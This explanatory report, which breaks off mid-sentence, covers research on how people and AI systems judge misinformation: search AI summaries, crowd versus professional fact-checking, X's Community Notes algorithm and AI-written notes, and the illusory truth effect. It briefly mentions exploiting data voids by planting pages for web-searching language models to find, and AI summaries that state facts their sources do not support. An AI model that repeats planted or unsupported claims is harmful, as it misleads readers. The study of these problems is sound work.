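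AI summaries in search results can change opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages about debated health issues. Some pages had a summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and others had none. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and more when the summary was at the top of the page. The experiment measured attitudes on contested questions, so it can't show whether the summaries made people better or worse at recognising false claims.

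Whether AI helps depends partly on the product. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked 30 questions about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots were less likely than traditional search results to leave a false story unchallenged, but the AI summaries on search pages were more likely than those results to do so. A results page passed this test if it contained at least one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood. The test was therefore lenient toward traditional search, since a real reader might have clicked on a different link.

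Data voids remain a problem for AI systems that search the web because these systems also depend on what is available online. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how someone could exploit a gap in reliable coverage by publishing pages for a language model to find. It also cites research that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to such gaps rather than to the volume of propaganda. Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, likewise found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) reports that Google's traditional search results are more likely than its AI search tools to draw on popular websites and on government and educational institutions.

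The wording of a query still matters. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) compared summaries for neutral and conspiratorial searches about two theories. The older theory, "chemtrails", claims that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme. The newer one claims that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to control residents. The summaries generally rejected both theories, though often with little explanation. But 12.5% of the summaries about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A query such as "15 minute city segregation" could produce a noticeably different summary from "15-minute cities", much as "engineered" changed the results for "famine".

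A summary can also be correct without its sources supporting it. The AI company Oumi found that Google's AI summaries were accurate about nine times in ten, but about half contained facts their sources did not support. TechSpot reports that such mismatches rose from 37% to 56% of searches after Google moved to a newer model in February 2026. Someone who pastes a chatbot's claim into Google to check it may therefore get another AI-generated answer, one influenced by the claim's wording and possibly unsupported by the linked pages.

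## Small crowds of laypeople compared with professional fact-checkers

People who check claims alone make many mistakes, whether or not they search online. Combining several people's judgments can help, because one person's mistake may offset another's. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* retells the best-known example, in which the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. Nobody guessed the exact weight, but the average was off by only one pound. In autumn 2021, two research teams published tests of whether combining judgments works for news and reached opposite conclusions.

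### Crowds that seemed to match the professionals

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 articles from a set of 207. Facebook supplied the articles, using algorithms that favoured widely shared stories, civic and health topics, and content likely to be false or misleading. Participants saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each article and rated it on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased it was. The researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score. Three professional fact-checkers used the same scales but read every article in full and researched its central claim.

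Each article received about 100 lay ratings. The researchers randomly drew crowds of different sizes from these, always with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and correlated each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. Their benchmark was the average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings, which was 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). Crowds of eight who saw the source reached 0.58, and crowds of 12 who did not see it reached 0.57, neither of which differed significantly from the benchmark. Crowds of 22 who saw the source reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. A crowd of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

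Finding no significant difference does not establish that the crowds matched the fact-checkers, since the 95% confidence interval for the crowd of eight ran from 0.51 to 0.65. The comparison also favored the crowds, because Allen and colleagues scored them against the average of three fact-checkers but scored each fact-checker against only one other. An average is easier to agree with because some of the individual fact-checkers' quirks cancel out.

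Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, provide figures that show how much this matters. In their study, one journalist's ratings correlated at 0.65 with another's, but at 0.73 with the average of three others. If k raters are interchangeable and any two of them correlate at r, a further rater of the same kind should correlate with their average at

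r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

With three fact-checkers and r = 0.62, this comes to about 0.72, so a fourth fact-checker would probably have done better than the crowd's 0.66. Resnick and colleagues point out that the appendix to the Allen paper contains a fairer comparison, which scores both the crowds and the professionals against single fact-checkers. Even crowds of fifty did slightly worse than one professional in that comparison, though their result is still impressive given that they read only two sentences and did no research.

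### From ratings to verdicts

Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could identify true articles. They counted an article as true if "true" was the fact-checkers' most common verdict, and as not true if the fact-checkers mostly called it false, misleading or impossible to determine. Crowds of 26 who saw the source achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, which means they would rate a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen not-true one 86% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

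The AUC of 0.86 measures how well the crowd's scores separated true articles from false ones, not the share of articles it labelled correctly. Labelling articles requires a cutoff score above which an article counts as true. The researchers found the best cutoff using 80% of the articles and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy was 82.6% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74.2% for the rest. Even when the professionals were unanimous, the crowd got more than one in six articles wrong. These figures do not give the crowd's false acceptance rate.

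Laypeople supplied the ranking, but professionals were still needed to set the cutoff for "true," which came from articles they had already rated.

### When the experts disagree

The three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, close to the 0.42 among the fact-checkers in the search experiments by Aslett and colleagues. The correlations between pairs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, which implies that two agreed closely and the third often differed from both.

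The researchers discussed the first 20 articles with the fact-checkers and found reasoned differences of opinion, so carelessness does not seem to explain the disagreement. Four experienced journalists who rated the same articles did not agree much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.67. An earlier study that Allen and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of two leading fact-checking organisations, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact.

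When a crowd disagrees with a contested label, either the crowd or the label may be wrong. There may also be no single right answer, as when an article's facts are accurate but its headline exaggerates them. Some of the drop from 82.6% to 74.2% therefore probably reflects the difficulty of defining a correct answer.

Disagreement among experts also lowers the standard that a crowd has to meet. The fact-checkers correlated with one another at 0.69 on non-political articles but only 0.56 on political ones. The crowd agreed with them about equally well on both, so it compared more favourably with them on politics because they agreed less with one another. In *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (2021), an early version of the Resnick paper, journalists agreed even less. On 98 articles from fringe sites, they correlated with one another at just 0.47, and the average of three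 journalists correlated with a fourth at 0.57. Nineteen laypeople who had searched for evidence were enough to beat the three-journalist panel, but beating such a low benchmark is weak evidence that they had found the truth.

A crowd's agreement with experts also depends on which experts are chosen. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020) collected over 4,000 ratings of 50 articles on climate science from journalists, scientists, journalism students and freelance workers. The journalists and scientists used different criteria and sometimes disagreed. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which summarises this research, the crowd's ratings were closer to the journalists' than to the scientists'. A crowd that agrees with journalists about a scientific article may therefore have recognised good reporting without being able to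 judge the science.

Fact-checking organisations also use different rating scales. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd ratings on a five-level scale with verdicts from PolitiFact, which uses six levels, and the Australian organisation RMIT ABC Fact Check, which uses three. The researchers therefore had to group the verdicts to test whether a coarser scale improved agreement. AI developers face similar choices when they compare their raters with experts. A claim that the raters agree with experts as often as experts agree with one another means little unless the reader knows how often experts agree.

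### Crowds that fell short

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, gave the crowd a harder test. They selected popular new articles much as in the search experiments, but only from low-quality sites. About 90 Americans and six professional fact-checkers rated each article within 72 hours of its publication. The study collected 12,883 lay ratings of 135 articles.

The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct answer and formed crowds of up to 25 people. Both randomly chosen and politically balanced crowds stayed below 63% accuracy under simple rules such as taking the most common answer. The benchmark was 72.8%, the rate at which one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others. Crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

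The team also trained machine-learning algorithms to predict the label from the crowd's answers. Most did no better than the simple rules, but two reached 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test. Because the team tried several algorithms, some of the best one's lead may be due to chance. In *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study, a co-author says there is little evidence that a real-time crowd is sufficient on its own.

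### Why the verdicts differed

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 from Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sites | 135 popular articles, all from low-quality sites |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Up to 72 hours |
| What laypeople read | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |
| Main measure for crowds | Correlation with the average of three fact-checkers | Share of verdicts matching the fact-checkers' most common one |
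| Benchmark | Correlation between two fact-checkers | Share of one fact-checker's verdicts matching the others' most common one |

The choice of articles probably made Godel's test harder. A publisher's reputation is a useful clue when some articles come from respected newspapers and others from dubious sites, but much less useful when they all come from dubious sites. In *A Modest Ox*, members of the Godel team mention preliminary findings that people judge mainstream news better than news from low-quality sites. Allen and colleagues found that crowds did much better on headlines that researchers had picked by hand than on the Facebook articles. Allen's team could not inspect how Facebook had chosen those articles, so they couldn't rule out that the company had supplied easy ones.

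Timing may also have helped Allen's crowd, since people had had months to hear that a false story was false. But *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) found that crowd workers accurately judged recent statements about COVID-19. The workers also had to supply evidence for their answers.

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. Allen's 0.62 benchmark was too low for a fair comparison. Godel's benchmark was also imperfect, because it scored each fact-checker against a smaller panel that left that person out. Resnick and colleagues say the resulting error could go in either direction. Unlike a majority vote, a cutoff fitted to expert labels can also correct for a crowd that is generally too trusting or too suspicious. Godel's simple rules used people's own verdicts without this correction.

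Chance could also explain the gap between a crowd at 62% accuracy and a fact-checker at 69%. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 articles and a true accuracy of 65%, measured accuracy could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. They conclude that the crowd and the fact-checker could be equally good.

To compare the studies more directly, Resnick and colleagues had new participants rate 368 articles drawn from both projects. One group only read the articles. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third reviewed links from the second. For each task, 54 people rated every article, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The researchers scored both crowds and panels of journalists by how well they predicted another journalist's ratings.

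| Task | Laypeople needed to equal one journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read it and search for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and review others' links | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

The results were similar for both sets of articles, so the choice of articles is less likely to explain the whole disagreement. But these participants rated the articles weeks or months after publication. It therefore remains plausible that crowds judge articles poorly in the first few days and that this explains Godel's result, although none of the three studies varied the timing alone.

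The benefit of searching is compatible with Aslett and colleagues' finding that searching made people more likely to believe false articles, because the two findings measure different things. If searching made everyone rate every article as somewhat more accurate, more false articles would pass as true, but the correlation with journalists' ratings would not change. Searching could also improve the crowd's ranking of articles while raising its overall level of belief. The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with, since 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read.

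### Evidence from other crowds

The research as a whole is more favourable to crowds than Godel's result alone suggests. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies with different designs, materials and participants and found that crowd ratings correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings. Three of the four reviewers had also worked on the Allen study. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the review found that crowds of about 20 can be enough and that Democrats' and Republicans' biases largely cancel out in a balanced crowd. The reviewers also warn that a popular belief may be false and that organised groups could manipulate the ratings.

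Crowds can rank claims well even where individuals are gullible. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, asked people to rate headlines about COVID-19. Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom did, yet the average ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy in every country. The researchers chose headlines that were clearly true or clearly false, some of them from the World Health Organization's list of myths, so the task was easier than judging a new and partly misleading article.

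In all of these studies, researchers assigned the articles, and participants had little reason or opportunity to manipulate the result. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, excluded the Allen and Godel studies from their review because neither tested a system in public use. In Community Notes on X, which is such a system, contributors choose which posts to annotate.

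### What voting does to scattered and shared errors

Suppose that 11 people judge a claim independently and each has a 65% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. With p as each person's chance of being right, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. For p = 0.65, the result is about 85%, a gain of 20 points over a single judge. But suppose a claim is misleading enough to lower each person's chance to 45%. The same formula then gives 37%, so the majority does worse than one person would.

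| Number of judges | Majority right on an ordinary claim (p = 0.65) | Majority right on a misleading claim (p = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 11 | 85% | 37% |
| 25 | 94% | 31% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 16% |

Overall accuracy can hide this decline. If 80 of 100 claims are ordinary and 20 are misleading, a single judge gets about 61% right. A crowd of 101 gets about 83% right, even though it gets most of the misleading claims wrong.

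Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth, a systematic error shared by the rater's group, and individual noise. Averaging the ratings of n independent people divides the typical size of the noise by √n but leaves the shared error unchanged. Their data fit this description. The ratings of two random laypeople who had searched for evidence correlated at 0.47, while the averages of two random crowds of 18 correlated at 0.94. Repeating the exercise with another 18 laypeople would therefore give nearly the same answers, including the same mistakes. Yet a crowd of 18 correlated with a journalist at only 0.74, partly because of the journalist's own noise and partly because of differences between laypeople and journalists.

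Members of Godel's crowds also seem to have made many of the same errors. Individual participants accepted 57% of true stories and 37% of false ones, which implies about 60% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each. If 25 such people made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 85% of the time, but the actual crowds of 25 were right only about 62% of the time. Disputed labels explain part of the difference, since even a fact-checker matched the others' verdict only about 70% of the time. The rest suggests that people tended to get the same articles wrong. That is plausible for false news because, as *A Modest Ox* observes, its creators design it to deceive people.

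Scattered errors do much less harm. Allen and colleagues found that people who scored higher on political knowledge or analytic thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Removing the lower-scoring half did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, though it roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. Political balance similarly helps when the two sides make opposite mistakes, but not when they make the same one. Allen and colleagues also warn that a majority could endorse falsehoods about a minority group.

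Raters can lose their independence by seeing the same evidence. In the Resnick study, people who reviewed a common set of links agreed with one another more than people who searched for themselves. A single reviewer predicted a journalist's rating about as well as a single searcher, but in groups of five or more, the searchers predicted it better. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the reviewers made the same mistakes because they saw the same links. Greater agreement among raters is therefore not a reliable sign of greater accuracy.

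Other experiments have improved a crowd's average estimate by making its members' estimates differ more. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by Navajas and colleagues in which people estimated quantities such as the number of bridges in Paris. Before answering, some considered whether the number was above or below 10, and others whether it was above or below 349. These starting points made individual estimates worse but the average better, because they pulled people in opposite directions. This works less well for a true-or-false question about a persuasive falsehood, because the only possible error is to judge it true.

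*Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) explores replacing human crowds with language-model agents that imitate people with different backgrounds. If all the agents run on the same model, they may make the same factual errors whatever backgrounds they imitate, so adding agents does not automatically add independent judgments.

Human raters who read the same AI answer can also make the same mistake. If one misses an error because they are tired, another may catch it, but most will miss a plausible error that few non-experts could notice. The same applies to lay judges voting on AI debates. A majority vote corrects mistakes that only a few raters make, but when an answer is so misleading that each rater will probably miss the error, the majority of a hundred raters is more likely to be wrong than a single rater.

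## Community Notes on X

A crowd can also go wrong because most of its members share a political view. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), tries to avoid this by publishing a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Volunteers choose the posts, write the notes and rate one another's work. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). AI systems now write many of the notes, so the programme is also a very large test of laypeople judging AI-written text.

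### How X chooses which notes to publish

A note is a short text, usually with links, that corrects a post or adds missing context. New contributors start by rating notes and can write them once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, as Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) explain in *Community Notes*. Raters call each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. Notes that reach "helpful" status appear under the post for everyone. The rest stay hidden, either because raters found them unhelpful or because they need more ratings. X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks.

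The ratings feed into a bridging algorithm, a rule that favours content approved by people who usually disagree with one another. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a technique called matrix factorisation. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula for the rating that contributor u should give note n:

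predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the overall mean, which reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful;
- i_u, the rater intercept, which is higher for more generous raters;
- i_n, the note intercept, which is the note's appeal after allowing for the raters' generosity and viewpoints;
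- f_u and f_n, the viewpoint factors, which place the rater and the note on a single axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm finds the values that best match the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. The algorithm therefore attributes approval mostly to the viewpoint factors when a shared viewpoint could explain it. A note gets a high intercept only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful, and X generally publishes a note only if its intercept is above 0.4.

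Suppose that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each rater sits at either −1 (left) or +1 (right). With those values fixed, three notes would score as follows.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Found it helpful | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90, all "helpful" | 10, all "not helpful" | 90% | 0.20 | −0.50 | Held back |
| Note B | 50, of whom 40 "helpful" and 10 "not helpful" | 50, with the same split | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | Published |
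| Note C | 20, all "helpful" | None | 100% | 0.12 | −0.58 | Held back |

Note A would easily win a majority vote. But the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings is only 0.5, so subtracting μ leaves an intercept of 0.2. Note B has less support overall, but both sides give it an average of 0.8, so its intercept is 0.5. Note C might be excellent, but nobody on the right has rated it. Any intercept and viewpoint factor whose sizes add up to 0.7 would match its ratings, and the pair with the smallest penalty is an intercept of 0.12 and a factor of size 0.58.

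X's working system adds further checks, including a limit on the size of f_n. None directly tests whether a note is true, so a false note that both sides believe can still pass.

### Accurate notes and missing notes

Evidence on the accuracy of Community Notes is favourable but narrow. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals assessed 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% accurate. There are many authoritative sources on COVID-19, so the figure may not hold for a disputed event in a war or an election.

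The system's main weakness is that most proposed notes are not published. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, which found that 8.3% of all proposed notes were published, compared with 12% of those that cited a professional fact-check. Chuai and colleagues found a similar share, 10.0%, for notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found 9.4% for notes written since January 2024. In the latter count, 87.1% of notes were still waiting for enough ratings or enough agreement.

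Many of the unpublished notes are correct. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear (cited in Stewart and colleagues). The share of notes published also varies a lot by subject. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza.

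Raters disagree over more than politics. *Two Fault Lines* refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint axes instead of one, which improved its predictions of ratings it had not seen. The second axis seems to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on this axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. But people can agree about politics and still disagree about whether an official source settles a question, and a single axis can't represent both kinds of disagreement.

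Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured how often Community Notes covered posts that readers doubted, using 29,294 posts about which users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, questions such as "is this true?". Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Of the posts Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so many needed no correction. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were accurate, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear. Community Notes can therefore reduce false acceptance, but offers little help to a reader who doubts a true post.

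Notes also tend to arrive late. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025), posts that received a helpful note got it a median of 15.3 hours after publication. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took much longer. These notes took a median of 6.2 hours from being written to reaching helpful status, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone writes them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened.

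### Agreement that breaks down after publication

Contributors can keep rating a note after it appears, so its score can fall. Of the 43,782 published notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential accounts.

Notes received a surge of new ratings after publication. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, while those with opposing records became more negative. Chuai and colleagues estimate that this polarisation, especially the negative ratings, contributed substantially to the disappearances. The split along existing lines of disagreement suggests that many raters were reacting to whose side the note seemed to help, though some may have noticed a real mistake.

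This sensitivity to new ratings also makes the system vulnerable to manipulation. *Two Fault Lines* summarises simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups changed which notes appeared. The simulations do not measure how often anyone has manipulated the real system. They also suggest that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes.

Community Notes also relies on a narrower group of writers than its number of contributors suggests. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined about 1.8 million notes and found that the most active 10% of authors had written 58% of them, and the top 1% had written 28%. Writing became less concentrated as the programme expanded, but disagreement grew. Among posts with more than one note, 69% had notes that disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Many more people rate notes than write them, with about 605,000 active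 contributors a month compared with about 40,000 authors.

New authors have become less likely to keep writing notes. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suspected that people were giving up because nobody saw their notes. To test this, they compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.4 threshold for publication. They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing another note by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so the effect could be large or absent.

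### How much volunteers depend on professionals

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce a system modelled on Community Notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. If volunteers rely heavily on professional work, replacing the professionals could make the notes worse. Two research teams counted links to fact-checkers and came to different conclusions.

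Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of English notes. The share was 7% among notes with helpful status and 1% among those with unhelpful status. They concluded that successful community moderation "heavily relies" on professional fact-checking. Stewart and colleagues found such links in 3.2% of notes across all languages and called overall reliance minimal.

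| | Borenstein and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2021 to January 2025 | September 2024 to June 2025 |
| Notes counted | About 664,000, all in English | 671,358 in 79 languages |
| Notes excluded | Those saying a post was not misleading, and those containing "ad", "spam" or "phishing" | None from the period |
| What counted as a fact-checking link | Sites on a hand-made list, plus addresses containing terms such as "fact-check" | Sites of 185 organisations that belong to the International Fact-Checking Network |

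Language does not explain the gap, because the English notes in Stewart's data also had a rate of 3.2%. A more important factor is probably that Borenstein's team excluded about 312,000 English notes that were not correcting misinformation or that dealt with advertising and scams. If none of those linked to a fact-checker, including them would lower the 5% to about 3.4%. Borenstein's broader definition of a fact-checking link also raises the figure. An earlier study by Kangur and colleagues found only 1.2%, and Borenstein's team suggests that it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news.

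The studies all found that notes citing fact-checkers do better. In Stewart's data, 12.7% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.1% of other notes. But fact-checkers may have covered the claims that were easiest to settle, in which case those notes would have done better even without the link. The pattern varies by language. In Japanese, 25% of notes citing fact-checkers reached helpful status, about twice the overall rate, while in Italian they did slightly worse than average.

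Stewart's figures imply that only about 5% of published notes cite a certified fact-checker, so most notes would survive without those links, though notes on harder cases might not. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on posts tied to conspiracy theories or other broad narratives were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. A volunteer can often show that a photograph is old by linking to the original, but debunking a conspiracy theory may take days of research. Counting links also misses volunteers who learn from a fact-check and cite something else. "Minimal" seems to describe fairly how often volunteers cite professionals, but it understates how much they depend on them.

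Some of that professional work is now at risk. Stewart and colleagues report that only 26.7% of the network's members received no money from Meta. In a survey by the network, 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to publish less because of Meta's decision, and 8% said they might close. Meta's new system will also be harder to study because, according to Indicator, a publication that tracks the spread of AI notes on X, Meta and TikTok copied Community Notes without releasing comparable data.

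### Notes written by AI and rated by people

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes while only people rated them. X adopted this arrangement and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Indicator found that AI systems wrote about 11% of helpful notes that December and about 18% in early January 2026, and that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

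X now owns the largest AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, and versions of Grok research and draft the text. Other models, some trained on past human ratings, filter out drafts that raters would probably reject. If a note's early ratings are poor, the system deletes it. In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the raters' effort. People still covered posts that the AI writers missed. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

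AI notes appear to do well with raters. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Comparing these rates can mislead because AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. X also limits how many notes AI writers may submit if their success rate is low.

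In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 notes by their AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, though the advantage shrank towards both political extremes. Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and attracted fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

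The raters' reasons are more informative than their scores. Raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources (58% vs. 51%) and neutral language. In ratings that were less than fully favourable, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%), but were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (37% vs. 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

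All of these studies measure approval by raters, and the 97% accuracy figure comes from a study published before X allowed AI to write notes. These limits matter because X's AI writer learns from past ratings what people find helpful. Sound evidence can earn a good rating, but so can a neutral tone and respectable-looking links. Expert checks of a random sample of published AI notes would show whether notes rated helpful are still accurate. Comparing their accuracy with that of rejected notes would show whether raters were selecting the more accurate ones.

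Community Notes is now short of human attention. A note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer. X has also tried having an AI revise its drafts in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Human feedback improved the drafts, especially when someone challenged the main claim. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

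Many users now ask Grok instead of relying on the volunteers. Wack and Warren counted about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note, and only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link. They also cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Grok's answers appear within seconds and don't need approval from raters on both sides.

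## Why fluent, familiar and friendly falsehoods are believed

Raters on Community Notes praised AI-written notes partly for their neutral language. The way a statement is presented can change whether people believe it, even when the presentation has nothing to do with its truth. Psychologists attribute much of this effect to fluency, meaning how easy the statement is to read and understand. People tend to take that ease as a sign of truth.

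### Legible and repeated statements

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen and varied only the colour of the text. Some statements were in clearly legible blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the legible ones significantly more often.

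The effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) put it at d = 0.13, about a quarter of the usual effect of repeating a statement. In their own experiments, they taught people to associate fluency with falsehood. People learned this more easily when the fluency came from colour contrast than from repetition. Readers can perhaps learn to distrust polished text, but a claim they have seen several times may still feel true.

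People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting they are. They then judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

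For news headlines, the effect of repetition was 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34), roughly a seventh of the difference that Pfänder and Altay found between people's ratings of true and false news. Seeing a false headline once before is therefore unlikely to make it as believable as a true one. But the effect appears in laboratories and online, and Ye and colleagues found no sign that it depends on repeating the exact words, so a chatbot could make a false claim more familiar even if it rephrases it. Four experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found that repeating a claim can also make its source seem more credible.

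### Falsehoods that people know to be false

Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition raised belief in statements whether or not people had the relevant knowledge. Some of the statements contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

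Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people reach a verdict. In one, people search their memory first and use fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, a feeling of fluency can settle the matter before they search. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is:

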